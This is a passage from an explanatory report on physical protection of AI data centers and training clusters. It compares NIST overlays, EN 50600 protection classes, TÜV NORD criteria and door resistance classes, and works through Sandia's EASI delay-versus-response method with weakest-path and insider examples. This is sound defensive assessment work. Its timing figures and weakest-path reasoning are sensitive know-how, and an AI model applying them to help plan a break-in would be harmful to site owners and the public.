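All of this depends on the owner doing the analysis, and an owner can follow the catalogue without ever comparing a delay with a response time. The High baseline alone isn't enough for a site that expects capable thieves, such as one whose developer is worried about foreign intelligence services. NIST states that its baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who keep trying over a long period), and that organizations facing these threats will probably need further controls from the catalogue.

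### What a certificate tells an outsider

Two hypothetical data centers with very different protection against forced entry could both earn an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 Type II report. At the first, tested doors hold for at least five minutes, sensors raise an alarm when an attack on a door begins, and trained guards arrive in three minutes. The second has ordinary office doors with card readers, good cameras, and a contract with a security company whose nearest patrol is 25 minutes away. Its owner has assessed forced entry as unlikely, written down the reasons and accepted the risk. Both owners check badges, keep logs and remove former employees from the access list.

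The second site's ISO certificate shows a customer which organization and locations it covers, who issued it and when it expires. The customer can reasonably conclude that someone at the company is responsible for security and reviews it regularly, but the certificate doesn't describe the doors or the patrol. The statement of applicability would show whether the company uses the Annex A controls on perimeters and monitoring, but companies often keep it confidential, and listing a control as applicable doesn't establish that a barrier would delay an intruder for five minutes.

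The SOC 2 report is more informative, but companies generally share it only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. It includes the company's description of its controls and, in a Type II report, the auditor's tests and their results. For example, a customer might learn that the auditor sampled 25 access requests and found an approval for each. This is useful evidence that the company controls who gets a badge, but it is not evidence about forced entry. The report would address that only if the company listed a response time among its controls. Some companies also publish a shorter SOC 3 report, which leaves out the detailed tests.

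FedRAMP lets some outsiders see more. Under its 2026 rules, FedRAMP (2026) requires providers on its Rev5 route, which uses the SP 800-53 controls, to fill in every blank and record the values in a Security Decision Record that the program and its agency customers can review. If a provider had filled in PE-6(2) with seven minutes, an agency could see it, but the public generally could not. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives June 11, 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 certifications, which a newer scheme called 20x will replace.

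Class A certification reveals less about physical security. FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months as a basis for it and adds a few indicators of its own, on subjects such as network traffic, staff training and account management. Judging by their titles, none concerns the building. For physical security, a government certificate obtained this way therefore depends on whatever the provider's SOC 2 auditor examined. FedRAMP requires the complete report and warns providers that simply writing "see SOC 2 report" is not particularly helpful.

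FedRAMP says it dropped the word "authorization" partly because far too many people, inside and outside government, thought it meant that the whole federal government had accepted the risk of using a service. Each agency still has to decide that for itself. If federal officials could misread their own program's label, a private customer could easily take an ISO certificate as proof that a building would resist burglars.

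Supporters of risk-based controls can fairly argue that owners should keep response times private, because a public list would help an intruder choose a target. Keeping the times private would not by itself stop an assessor from confirming that guards would arrive before an intruder finished.

### Overlays

NIST addresses the problem of incomparable choices with overlays, which are ready-made sets of adjustments to the catalogue that a group of organizations can share. An overlay can add controls to a baseline, remove or modify them, explain how they apply to a particular technology, and fill in blanks in the controls with values the group has agreed on. NIST intends overlays for groups of similar systems and leaves the adjustments for a single system to its owner. Its suggested subjects for overlays include particular industries and threats, such as advanced persistent threats and insiders.

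An overlay for frontier training clusters could start from the High baseline and make the optional guards, barriers, mantraps and entrance tests compulsory. It could also set a time for the response action in PE-6(2) and specify rated doors under PE-3(7). The operators of any two sites that followed it would then have made the same commitments, and a customer could compare the sites.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends overlays on the SP 800-53 High baseline until someone writes a standard specifically for AI data centers. The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an overlay on SP 800-53 and specifies mantraps at every entrance.

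An overlay would still have to address the argument that sites differ. One fixed response time for every cluster would bring back the problem of the five-minute door. The overlay could instead set the same test for every owner, who would have to state the site's own delay and response times and show that the guards would arrive before an intruder could finish.

A private developer can, however, ignore an overlay unless a customer, an insurer or a government demands it. Several groups might also write competing versions. NIST warns that widely divergent overlays on the same topic may be counterproductive, and advises the groups involved to agree on one.

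## The case for protection classes: EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237

A NIST overlay could add rated doors and response times to a general catalogue of controls. Europe's data center standard, EN 50600, already refers to a timed test for doors. It also grades each room in a building separately, whereas ANSI/TIA-942 gives the building an overall rating.

CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology, received the proposal for a data center standard in 2011. The first comprehensive version followed in 2016, according to TÜV NORD's white paper *EN 50600 Data Center Standard* (2025). Part 1 covers general concepts, Part 2-1 building construction and Part 2-5 security systems. The series became the basis for the international series ISO/IEC 22237, whose Part 6 corresponds to Part 2-5 of EN 50600 and came out in February 2024. In late 2025 the international parts on cabling and management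 were still technical specifications, and committees were working on adding concepts from North America and Asia.

### A class for each space

CENELEC's *prEN 50600-1:2026* (2026) is a draft of Part 1 meant to replace the 2019 edition. CENELEC held a public enquiry on it from January to March 2026. Under the draft, the designer gives a protection class to each space, such as a computer room or a loading bay, and to each pathway that carries cables or pipes, rather than to the data center as a whole.

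One room has several protection classes because the standard treats different dangers separately. TÜV NORD's white paper lists unauthorized access, intrusion, fire, environmental events inside the data center, and environmental events outside it. Each has four classes except the last, which has three. The white paper calls it unfortunate that the same term, "protection class", is used for all of them. A room could be in class 4 against intrusion and class 2 against fire, so an owner who advertises a "class 4" room should say which danger the class refers to.

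The spaces form nested layers. The current Part 2-5 includes a four-layer model, according to the table of contents in a free preview from Slovenia's standards institute (SIST, 2021). The layers might be the fenced grounds, the building, the corridors and plant rooms, and the computer room. According to TÜV NORD, owners have to use at least three of the four classes against unauthorized access, so they can't put everything behind one locked door.

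The preview also lists diagrams of "protection class islands" and the connections between them. A training cluster that fills several halls would probably have such islands, connected by optical fiber. Giving each hall a high class doesn't protect the fiber outside, which is why the standard also assigns classes to pathways.

### The 2021 revision

CENELEC's *EN 50600-2-5:2016* (2016) already referred to burglar-resistant doors by listing EN 1627, the source of the resistance classes RC2 and RC3, among its references. But break-ins did not yet have separate classes. The scope of the earlier international version, which BSI (the British Standards Institution) reproduces, includes construction under unauthorized access and doesn't list intrusion separately.

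In 2021 CENELEC added a clause with four protection classes against intrusion into data center spaces. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* also lists intrusion as a separate item. A building can be good at controlling access and bad at resisting forced entry. Card readers and visitor rules keep out people without permission, but they don't stop someone who forces the door. Separate classes prevent an owner from making up for a weak wall with a better badge system.

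The revision also split the requirements between two documents. EN 1627 no longer appears among the references in the preview of Part 2-5, but it does appear in Part 2-1, on construction (previewed in SIST, 2021). Part 2-1 has sections on the boundaries between protection classes, outdoors and inside the building, while Part 2-5 covers alarms and access control. An architect can therefore choose the doors from one document while an alarm engineer places the sensors from the other, but someone still has to check that the alarm goes off early enough for the door's delay to be useful.

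### Delay and response in the draft

The draft of Part 1 recommends barriers that delay intruders for longer than defenders need to stop them, a comparison missing from ANSI/TIA-942's public summaries. If an intruder must pass several barriers, designers add the delays together.

The idea is probably older than the draft. CENELEC's list of significant changes since 2019 doesn't include it, and an undated feature in the trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres describes EN 50600 in much the same way. According to the feature, designers judge each layer by how long it delays a person, with or without machinery, compared with how long police or guards need to arrive in force. The feature also criticizes the standard for giving principles without practical examples.

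However, the comparison is only a recommendation. According to TÜV NORD's white paper, "shall" marks a requirement in EN 50600 and "should" marks advice that an owner may ignore and still conform. The draft uses "should" for this comparison and gives no number of minutes for either the delay or the response.

The draft's rule for adding delays also omits the condition that delay counts only after detection. If the first alarm is on the second of two doors, the total should include only the second door's delay.

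Part 2-5 does cover detection. Its contents include a section on the level of intrusion detection and a table of options for it, and its references include European standards for intruder alarms, alarm transmission and alarm receiving centers. None of the headings mentions guards or a response time, but this is weak evidence, because a rule about guards could appear under any of the four classes. BSI's *BS EN 50600-2-5*, an introduction to the British edition, describes protection against intrusion as a combination of structural resistance, organizational measures and technical security. The organizational measures could well include a guard contract.

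Part 2-1 also advises owners who are choosing a location to consider whether security personnel are available there. This is sensible for a training cluster in a remote area, where the nearest police may be far away, but it is again a recommendation and includes no number.

### Which door for which class

National standards bodies sell the full text of Parts 2-1 and 2-5, and the free previews end before the requirements for each class. The best public evidence on the doors comes from TÜV NORD, an auditor. Its white paper describes the four intrusion classes as "aligned to EN 1627", and *Trusted Site Infrastructure* (2024), also called TSI.STANDARD, lists the company's criteria for certifying data centers. One criterion, which applies only to owners who also want a certificate for EN 50600 or ISO/IEC 22237, requires areas in protection classes 3 and 4 to meet resistance class RC2 under EN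 1627. For the other protection classes, the resistance depends on the owner's risk analysis.

RC2 means three minutes of resistance in the laboratory test, according to the manufacturer TORMAX. *Herstellerverzeichnis Türen / Tore* (Bayerisches Landeskriminalamt, 2025), the Bavarian police's list of door makers, recommends at least RC2 for new buildings and conversions generally, not only for sites that expect capable attackers.

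Classes 3 and 4 have the same minimum door, but class 4 is harder to reach because TÜV NORD requires class 3 areas to surround it completely. An intruder would have to get through two RC2 boundaries, for a total of six minutes plus the walk between them.

These minutes apply to individual products, not whole buildings. CEN's *EN 1627:2021* (2021) covers doors, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters. In the earlier break-in example, the five-minute door accounted for less than half of the eleven minutes the intruder needed.

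A certificate also can't guarantee that a door will perform as rated once installed. Police in the German state of Lower Saxony (LKA Niedersachsen) warn in *Tueren und Tore* that burglar-resistant doors work only if installers follow the manufacturer's instructions. Intruders may not use the door at all. Intelligent Data Centres describes a London burglary in which thieves entered a data center through the roof and took several servers. TÜV NORD's criteria address this by applying resistance classes to the walls, ceilings, windows and ducts around the IT rooms as well as the doors.

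### Alarms and guards in TÜV NORD's criteria

TSI.STANDARD has four levels of its own, which cover power, cooling and fire protection as well as security. The table shows what version 4.6, from November 2024, requires for IT rooms at each level.

| Level | Boundary with public areas | Where intrusion alarms go | Security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RC2 | On-call staff | No criterion |
| 2 | RC2 | A permanently staffed station | No criterion |
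| 3 | RC3, or two RC2 boundaries with intrusion monitoring | A permanently staffed station | Close to the site |
| 4 | Same as Level 3 | A permanently staffed station | On the premises |

At Level 3, TÜV NORD states that the permissible time for security staff to arrive "is determined by the existing protective measures". The guards' deadline therefore depends on how long the building can delay an intruder, so stronger doors allow them more time. This performance requirement is binding at Level 3, unlike the advice in the draft of Part 1.

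The criterion doesn't explain how to calculate the permissible time. One auditor might add up the doors' resistance times from the first alarm and compare the total with a timed drill, while another might accept a contract with a nearby guard company. TÜV NORD says its published list is only a rough guide and that the exact interpretation requires a discussion with the company, so its auditors may have a method that isn't in the list.

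Level 4 puts the guards on the premises but sets no arrival time. In a small building this hardly matters, but on a campus with several large halls, a guard at the main gate could be minutes away from the room under attack. TÜV NORD also asks only that staff be able to investigate alarms promptly, and they may not be able to stop a group of intruders.

Level 3 allows either one RC3 boundary or two RC2 boundaries, and comparing them shows how much the alarm's position matters. The figures below use three minutes for RC2 and five for RC3, and exclude walking time between the two RC2 boundaries.

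| Boundary | Delay left if the alarm comes at the start of the attack | Delay left if the alarm comes once the first boundary is open |
|---|---|---|
| One RC3 | 5 minutes | None |
| Two RC2 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

The two options are nearly equal if the alarm comes early, but the pair of weaker boundaries is clearly better if it comes late, because the second one still stands between the intruder and the computers. TÜV NORD's general criterion for Levels 3 and 4 requires monitoring that can detect someone intruding or crossing the boundary. A sensor that reacts only to the crossing would appear to meet this criterion, but the guards would then get no warning while the intruder was breaking through the first door.

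Several other criteria include times. TÜV NORD gives fences resistance times of two, five and ten minutes for boundaries that need RC2, RC3 and RC4 quality, respectively. The two-minute figure is a minute shorter than TORMAX's for an RC2 door, and EN 1627 doesn't list fences among its products, so the same RC label doesn't guarantee the same delay. If someone leaves an important door open, a local alarm has to sound within one minute, and at Levels 3 and 4 a staffed office gets the alarm after two. These limits help guard against carelessness, but they don't set how quickly guards must respond.

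Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the initials BSI with the British institution, also publishes guidance on protecting computer centers. TÜV NORD bases its criteria partly on that office's baseline-protection catalogues and its measures for very high availability, so the two probably agree on the general approach. But TÜV NORD also drew on other standards and on over 2,000 projects of its own, so its criteria don't establish that the office requires a particular resistance class or a time for guards to arrive.

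### Why grade rooms and test doors

The main practical objection to timed ratings is that somebody has to attack the building to measure them. Protection classes avoid this because the auditor can rely on laboratory tests of the doors. At Levels 3 and 4, TÜV NORD asks for a test certificate or an installer's certificate for the resistant parts of the IT rooms' boundary.

Grading by room lets owners spend the most where a theft would do the most harm. TÜV NORD's criteria require at least class 3 protection against unauthorized access for computer rooms, telecommunications rooms, cooling equipment, electrical distribution and fuel systems. A developer could go further and put only the storage that holds checkpoints in class 4. If the whole site had a single grade, the developer would have to pay for class 4 protection around the chillers as well or accept less protection for the checkpoints.

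EN 50600 also keeps security separate from backup power. Owners choose an availability class, which describes spare equipment and supply paths, and then choose protection classes for the rooms. An owner could therefore choose availability class 2 for a training cluster and protection class 4 for its most valuable rooms. Under the first edition of ANSI/TIA-942, the lowest grade would have set the overall rating.

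TÜV NORD gives up some of this advantage by combining everything into one level again. It partly makes up for this by marking a subject as "extended" on the certificate if the site meets all of the next level's requirements for it. A Level 2 site that meets all the Level 3 security requirements can therefore have its security marked as "extended".

Laws and insurance terms can also refer to the standard. TÜV NORD's white paper mentions a 2023 Greek law that uses Part 2-5 as a minimum standard for fire protection in new data centers, and suggests that insurers could require compliance with EN 50600 or offer lower rates for it. If CENELEC added response times to the series, a government could adopt them by citing a document that builders and auditors already know.

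### What the certificates leave open

EN 50600 has no official evaluation scheme. According to TÜV NORD's white paper, certification companies therefore interpret the standard in their own ways and issue certificates that are hard to compare. TÜV NORD has an interest in saying this because it sells its own criteria as the solution, but the explanation fits the way the standard works. Many of its requirements apply only if the owner's risk analysis finds a risk, and the standard often doesn't specify which measure would then be enough.

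That risk analysis can miss the theft of model weights from a training cluster. The draft of Part 1 defines the risk of an event by the disruption it causes to the data center's service, and its examples of impact range from the loss of a minor function to the loss of a critical one or of human life. A thief could copy the weights without causing any of these, so an owner who followed the definition literally could rate the theft as low-risk and choose the protection classes accordingly. A careful owner would probably include theft anyway, because the draft says to consider attacks by staff and outsiders, and BSI's introduction mentions the security of the stored data.

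Two sites with the same protection classes and doors can differ in whether guards arrive before an intruder finishes. Two hypothetical data centers each have a class 4 computer room inside a class 3 area, with an RC2 door at each boundary. At both, an alarm goes off as soon as someone attacks the outer door. The intruder needs three minutes for that door, one for the corridor, three for the inner door and two to take what is inside, nine in total. The first site has its own guards, who arrive in four minutes, while the second relies on a patrol that takes 15.

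| Site | Doors | Time the intruder needs | Guards arrive after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two RC2 | 9 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 minutes before the end |
| Second | Two RC2 | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | 6 minutes too late |
| Second, with stronger doors | Two RC3 | 13 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 minutes too late |
| Second, with a closer patrol | Two RC2 | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 2 minutes before the end |

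The two sites have the same doors, alarms and protection classes, but the patrol would catch the thief only at the first. Upgrading both doors at the second site by a full resistance class would improve the site's description on paper but wouldn't fix the problem. Moving the patrol closer would fix it without changing any protection class.

Both sites could also hold the same certificate. TÜV NORD issues EN 50600 certificates at Levels 2 to 4, and its security criteria for Level 2 don't require an on-site guard service, so it apparently doesn't read the standard as setting a response time for every data center. At Level 3, an auditor who applied the rule on reaction times strictly would fail the second site, because a 15-minute response is slower than its doors and alarms allow.

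CENELEC could fix much of this by changing "should" to "shall" in the draft of Part 1 and requiring owners to record the delay after the first alarm alongside the guards' arrival time. An auditor could then fail the second site at any level. The owner would still have to decide which barriers' delays to add up, since a building usually has several routes to the computer room and an intruder can take the quickest.

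## The case for rating a whole site by time

Nuclear security engineers estimate the chance that guards would reach an intruder in time on each route into a site, then use the lowest result as the score for the whole site. Rodriguez (2007), in *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a lesson from a Sandia training course, calls the route with the lowest score the most vulnerable path. A site with a strong front entrance and a weak loading bay therefore gets the loading bay's score.

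The score is a probability of interruption between 0 and 1. It depends on the guards as much as on the building, so it can fall when an owner signs a cheaper guard contract, even if the doors stay the same.

### A method for a pocket calculator

The best-known way to calculate the score comes from Sandia in the 1970s. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) presented programs rewritten for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission so that users could change one number without re-entering the rest, and recommended EASI for quick first estimates.

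In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a saboteur crosses a fence and a yard, gets through two locked doors and reaches a vital piece of equipment. A camera has a 0.3 chance of detecting the saboteur halfway across the yard, and a sensor on each door has a 0.97 chance. Each alarm has a 0.9 chance of reaching the guards, who take four minutes on average to respond. The building's probability of interruption is only 0.35, even with two excellent sensors.

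The door sensors add little because they react only once a door is open. After the outer door opens, the saboteur needs 3.6 minutes to finish, slightly less than the four minutes the guards need to respond. After the inner door opens, the guards have only six seconds. Most of the score therefore comes from the weak camera, and raising its chance of detection to 0.8 raises the score to 0.75. Keeping the weak camera but halving the response time to two minutes raises the score more, to 0.91, because the outer door's alarm then usually gives the guards enough time.

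### Deriving the formula

An analyst first divides a path into steps, such as crossing a yard or getting through a door, and notes which steps begin with a chance of detection. *D* is the chance of detection at one of these points, and it depends on both the sensor and the person who checks the alarm. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, IAEA guidance from July 2025, multiplies the probabilities for the two. If a sensor reacts nine times in ten and an operator recognizes eight real intrusions in ten, *D* is 0.72.

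The alarm must then reach the guards, with a chance *C*. The chance that the guards get an alarm from this point is

*A* = *D* × *C*

Responders must also arrive before the intruder finishes, so the time the intruder still needs has to be longer than the response time. Both times vary, and EASI treats each as normally distributed, meaning that values cluster around an average and become rarer further from it. The standard deviation measures the spread, and about two thirds of values fall within one standard deviation of the average.

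If the steps are independent, the analyst can add up their averages and also their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. The guards' lead over the intruder then has an average *m* and a standard deviation *s*:

*m* = average time the intruder still needs − average response time

*s* = √(variance of the time the intruder still needs + variance of the response time)

The chance that the guards arrive in time is

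*R* = Φ(*m*/*s*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate. Bennett and Sasser closely approximated it with e^(1.7*m*/*s*) / (1 + e^(1.7*m*/*s*)), which their calculators could handle.

When the two average times are equal, *m* is zero and *R* is 0.5. Under the old military rule of thumb that total delay should equal response time, the guards therefore have only an even chance of arriving in time, even if the first sensor never misses.

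On a path with several sensors, a later alarm matters only if the guards have not already received an earlier one. The probability of interruption is

P(I) = *A*₁*R*₁ + (1 − *A*₁)*A*₂*R*₂ + (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)*A*₃*R*₃ + …

Each term covers the case in which a particular sensor is the first to alert the guards. Only one of these cases can happen in a single break-in, so the analyst can add the terms.

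*Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) gives a slightly different version of the formula. It counts the chance of communication only once, so if the message about the first detection doesn't get through, a later alarm can't make up for it. The two versions give the same result when communication is certain.

### Finding the critical detection point

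If the times are fixed, an analyst can do the same job by hand. In the method Rivera and colleagues describe, the analyst starts at the end of the path and works backward, adding up the delays until the total exceeds the response time. The critical detection point is the start of the step that takes the total past the response time. If communication is certain, the probability of interruption is one minus the chance that every sensor up to that point misses the intruder.

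A designer can use the critical detection point to decide where to spend money. Sensors belong before that point and extra delay after it, where the guards are already on their way. Enough extra delay moves the point closer to the target, so more of the existing sensors can detect an intruder in time for the guards to intervene.

*Path Analysis*, a Sandia training exercise from 2011, has students upgrade an imaginary nuclear site one change at a time. With guards who take 146 seconds to respond, the probability of interruption is 0.54. Faster guards, at 90 seconds, raise it to 0.88, and two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 0.99. The students then add another sensor to a fence, which would count as an improvement on a feature list, but the probability stays at 0.99.

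When delay and response times vary, the critical detection point can change. It may be the outer door if the guards respond quickly, or the fence if they are slow. EASI avoids this problem by calculating, for each sensor, the probability that an alarm there would come early enough for the guards to respond in time.

### One site, three response times

This example uses an imaginary site and illustrative figures. An intruder crosses a fence and a yard, goes through an outer door, a corridor and the door of the computer hall, and then needs four minutes at the racks. The example assumes that any detection happens at the start of a step and that every alarm reaches the guards. The last column also assumes that the standard deviation of each step's time is 30 percent of its average.

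| Step | Chance of detection | Delay | Time still needed as the step starts | Standard deviation of that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 20 s | 540 s | 86 s |
| Yard | None | 40 s | 520 s | 86 s |
| Outer door | 0.9 | 90 s | 480 s | 85 s |
| Corridor | None | 30 s | 390 s | 81 s |
| Hall door | 0.9 | 120 s | 360 s | 80 s |
| Task at the racks | None | 240 s | 240 s | 72 s |

Suppose first that all times are fixed and the guards take 420 seconds to respond. The delays, added backward from the end of the attack, first total more than 420 seconds at the outer door, which is the critical detection point. The guards arrive in time if either the fence sensor or the outer door sensor detects the intruder. The chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the probability of interruption is 0.95.

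If the guards take 500 seconds, the outer door's alarm comes 20 seconds too late. The total exceeds 500 seconds only once the yard is included, and the yard has no sensor, so only an alarm at the fence comes in time and the probability falls to 0.50. If they take 600 seconds, even an alarm at the fence is a minute late and the probability is 0.

If the times vary, and the response time also has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its mean, the standard deviation for a 420-second response is 126 seconds. An alarm at the fence gives the guards an average lead of 540 − 420 = 120 seconds, with a standard deviation of √(86² + 126²), or about 153 seconds. Their chance of arriving in time is therefore Φ(120/153), or about 0.78. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other sensors and response times.

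| First alarm comes from | Chance of this | Guards in time, 420 s | Guards in time, 500 s | Guards in time, 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.591 | 0.382 |
| Outer door | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.653 | 0.454 | 0.273 |
| Hall door | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.344 | 0.205 | 0.112 |
| **Probability of interruption, varying times** | | **0.70** | **0.51** | **0.32** |
| **Probability of interruption, fixed times** | | **0.95** | **0.50** | **0** |

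For the 420-second response, the sum is 0.5 × 0.784 + 0.45 × 0.653 + 0.045 × 0.344 = 0.70.

The site has the same fence, doors and sensors in all six results. An auditor checking a list of required features would give it the same grade each time, even though the guards' chance of interrupting the intruder ranges from 0 to 0.95.

Letting the times vary also shows how much a fixed-time calculation can overstate a site's protection. At 420 seconds the guards have enough time on average, but a slow response or a quick intruder can use up the margin, so the score drops from 0.95 to 0.70. At 600 seconds the score rises from 0 to 0.32 because the guards are sometimes much faster than usual, but an owner could hardly call the site protected at that score.

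The 30 percent figure is a convention. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) reports that Sandia's spreadsheet version of EASI fills it in automatically. Bennett and Sasser's calculator example used only 4 percent for the guards, which would raise the imaginary site's score at 420 seconds from 0.70 to 0.81 even though the guards are no faster on average. An owner claiming the higher score should have drill records to support it.

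### Comparing upgrades

A time score also lets an owner compare very different purchases. Suppose the guards at the imaginary site take 500 seconds to respond and the owner can afford one improvement.

| Change | Fixed times | Varying times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Raise the fence's chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Add 120 seconds of delay at the hall door | 0.95 | 0.74 |
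| Cut the response time from 500 to 420 seconds | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The stronger hall door helps more than the better fence sensor because it gives the guards two extra minutes after an alarm at any of the three sensors. An alarm at the fence gives them an average lead of only 40 seconds, so they often arrive too late even when the sensor works. Treating the times as fixed leaves out these late arrivals, which makes the better fence sensor look almost as good as the other two changes.

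Resistance classes for doors, such as those in EN 1627, are one input to this comparison, but they don't show whether the next purchase should be a door.

### The weakest path

An analyst who examined only the main entrance might miss a much easier way in. Suppose the imaginary site also has a loading bay that opens directly into the computer hall. The fence and yard are the same, the bay door has a 0.9 chance of detection and takes 60 seconds to get through, and the racks still take 240 seconds. The whole path takes 360 seconds. With a fixed response time of 420 seconds, the probability of interruption is 0 on the loading bay path and 0.95 on the main entrance path, so the site's score is 0. With 30 percent variation, the loading bay path scores 0.26.

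Adding delay at the hall door would not change that score, because an intruder who uses the bay never reaches the hall door.

Real buildings have many more routes. Rodriguez draws them as an adversary sequence diagram, which lists the areas an intruder must cross and the doors, walls, gates and other ways to get from one area to the next. A simple sample site in the lesson has five layers with two, three, three, two and two ways through them, from the outside in, which gives 72 paths to the target. A thief who also has to get out can leave by a different path, which makes 5,184 combinations of entry and exit. Rodriguez describes a stricter goal of interrupting the thief before the material leaves its place, which involves only the 72 entry paths.

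EASI handles only one path at a time. Sandia National Laboratories advised users of the PC version to examine every path at a simple site and to use another program to find the weakest paths at a complex site. Later Sandia programs, ASSESS and ATLAS, search the whole diagram automatically, using a library of delays and chances of detection for common barriers.

Even this software searches only the routes that the analyst has drawn. If the diagram leaves out a cable duct or a wall that the hall shares with an office, the program will score the site too highly.

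### Uncertain delay times

According to the abstract of Bennett's 1977 paper, the method's usefulness depends on the user's ability to find the important paths and obtain suitable data.

Rivera and colleagues, all at Sandia, had good access to test data but found it limited. Budgets often allowed only six or fewer attempts at a task, and sometimes only one. Testers who repeated a task got faster, while an intruder typically has one chance. The laboratories had no standard test procedure, so an analyst reading an old report often couldn't tell how skilled the test team was.

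Analysts have usually responded by choosing pessimistic numbers, such as half the average delay. Rivera and colleagues object that the pessimism accumulates when every step on a long path gets an unusually low time. The total also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work, because a cautious estimate for one large task can be much longer than the sum of cautious estimates for the six parts it is split into.

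EASI has a milder form of the same problem. If the analyst split the imaginary site's 240 seconds of work at the racks into four independent 60-second steps, the standard deviation for that work would fall from 72 to 36 seconds. The site's score with a 420-second response would rise from 0.70 to 0.72, although the site had not changed. The difference is small because most of the variation comes from the guards' response time.

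Rivera and colleagues proposed estimating a range of delay times for the whole path with Bayesian statistics, which combine prior expectations with whatever test results exist. They tried this on real test data for a path with seven barriers and 28 tasks, but withheld the details of the barriers for security reasons. Their distribution leaves room for an occasional very long delay and rules out negative times, which EASI's normal distribution allows in theory.

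| Method | Total delay |
|---|---|
| Sum of the average times | 3,227 s (54 minutes) |
| Half of each average, for a capable attacker | 1,614 s (27 minutes) |
| Bayesian estimate, middle value | 3,453 s (58 minutes) |
| Bayesian estimate, low end (2.5 percent of cases are shorter) | 2,295 s (38 minutes) |
| Bayesian estimate, high end (2.5 percent of cases are longer) | 14,311 s (almost 4 hours) |

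A critic of timed ratings could reasonably cite the last two rows. If Sandia's specialists can't say whether a path takes 38 minutes or four hours, an ordinary data center owner has little hope of certifying a delay to the nearest minute. Much of the spread comes from a single barrier, which accounts for about 70 percent of the average delay and itself ranges from 22 minutes to three hours.

But a rating needs only the low end of the range. The owner has to show that an intruder would nearly always take longer to complete the path than the guards take to respond, so it doesn't matter if some intruders need four hours. The low end in this test was 38 minutes, well above the 27 minutes from the pessimistic rule. A site whose guards respond in 30 minutes would therefore fail under the rule but pass under the statistical method. This could save the owner an expensive upgrade, provided the test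 teams were as capable as the intruders the owner expects.

A new data center also has an advantage over the old nuclear tests, because manufacturers can supply doors tested under a published procedure such as LPS 1175. Those tests help with doors and walls, but nobody publishes a comparable time for the longest step in the imaginary example, the intruder's work at a rack of AI chips.

### Simulating many intruders

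Other researchers have tried to replace the single score with a range. In 2014 the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) worked on an expression for the probability of interruption that includes uncertainty and variability. Setiawan, Chirayath and Kitcher (2019), in *MAPPS*, presented a program that examines many paths and finds the most vulnerable one. Andiwijayakusuma, Setiadipura and colleagues (2022), in *The development of EASI-based multi-path analysis code for nuclear security system*, also extended EASI to many paths and let its inputs vary, since the original uses a single value for each chance of detection.

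These programs generally use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results vary.

In 2023, Ozkutuk and Chirayath ran 100,000 simulations of a hypothetical nuclear research institute for *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*. The guards took a mean of 700 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 30 percent. Some simulated intruders chose a route at random. Others rushed and ignored the sensors, tried to stay hidden and ignored the barriers, or combined the two approaches. The best-informed intruders knew the layout, the protection and the critical detection point, and took the most vulnerable path. The program recalculated the critical detection point for each route instead of fixing it at one layer.

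The researchers also simulated an insider who disabled a sensor, a barrier or both. The table shows average probabilities of interruption for the least informed and best informed intruders.

| Insider's help | Random route | Most vulnerable path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Removes detection at one point | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Removes delay at one point | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Removes both | 0.79 | 0.73 |

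An intruder who knew the weakest path lowered the guards' chances by only 0.03, which suggests that this institute's routes were fairly evenly protected. An insider who removed both detection and delay lowered them by another 0.10. The individual results had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.09, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two sites would mean very little.

The researchers also compared the scores with the price of the detection equipment. One design costing about $19,000 scored 0.98, while designs costing about $28,000 scored between 0.6 and 0.98. The prices were rough, since the researchers multiplied a supplier's list prices by five to allow for nuclear-grade equipment and left out guards and barriers. Still, the comparison suggests that buying more features doesn't reliably increase protection, which fits the Sandia exercise in which the last fence sensor added nothing.

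Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2026) found in *Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system* that the critical detection point shifts from one simulation to the next. Scores covered a wider range when this point could move than when it was fixed in advance. The results were particularly sensitive to insiders and to variation in the guards' response.

All of this evidence comes from models of imaginary sites. It shows which inputs matter most, and the guards' response time is repeatedly among them, but it doesn't show that a real site with a score of 0.85 would stop 85 intruders in 100. A simulation that picks routes at random may also miss the worst one. Rivera and colleagues therefore describe analysts who use both kinds of program, first searching the full diagram for promising routes and then simulating those in more detail.

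*iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a newer platform that combines a 3D model of a nuclear plant with human participants and simulated robots. It is partly a response to the weaknesses of static models and tightly constrained field tests.

### Insiders and networked locks

Time-based scores are least useful for assessing the threat from an employee who is allowed in the room. If no sensor flags the employee's presence, every *D* in the formula is zero, and so is the probability of interruption, no matter how strong the doors are or how close the guards are.

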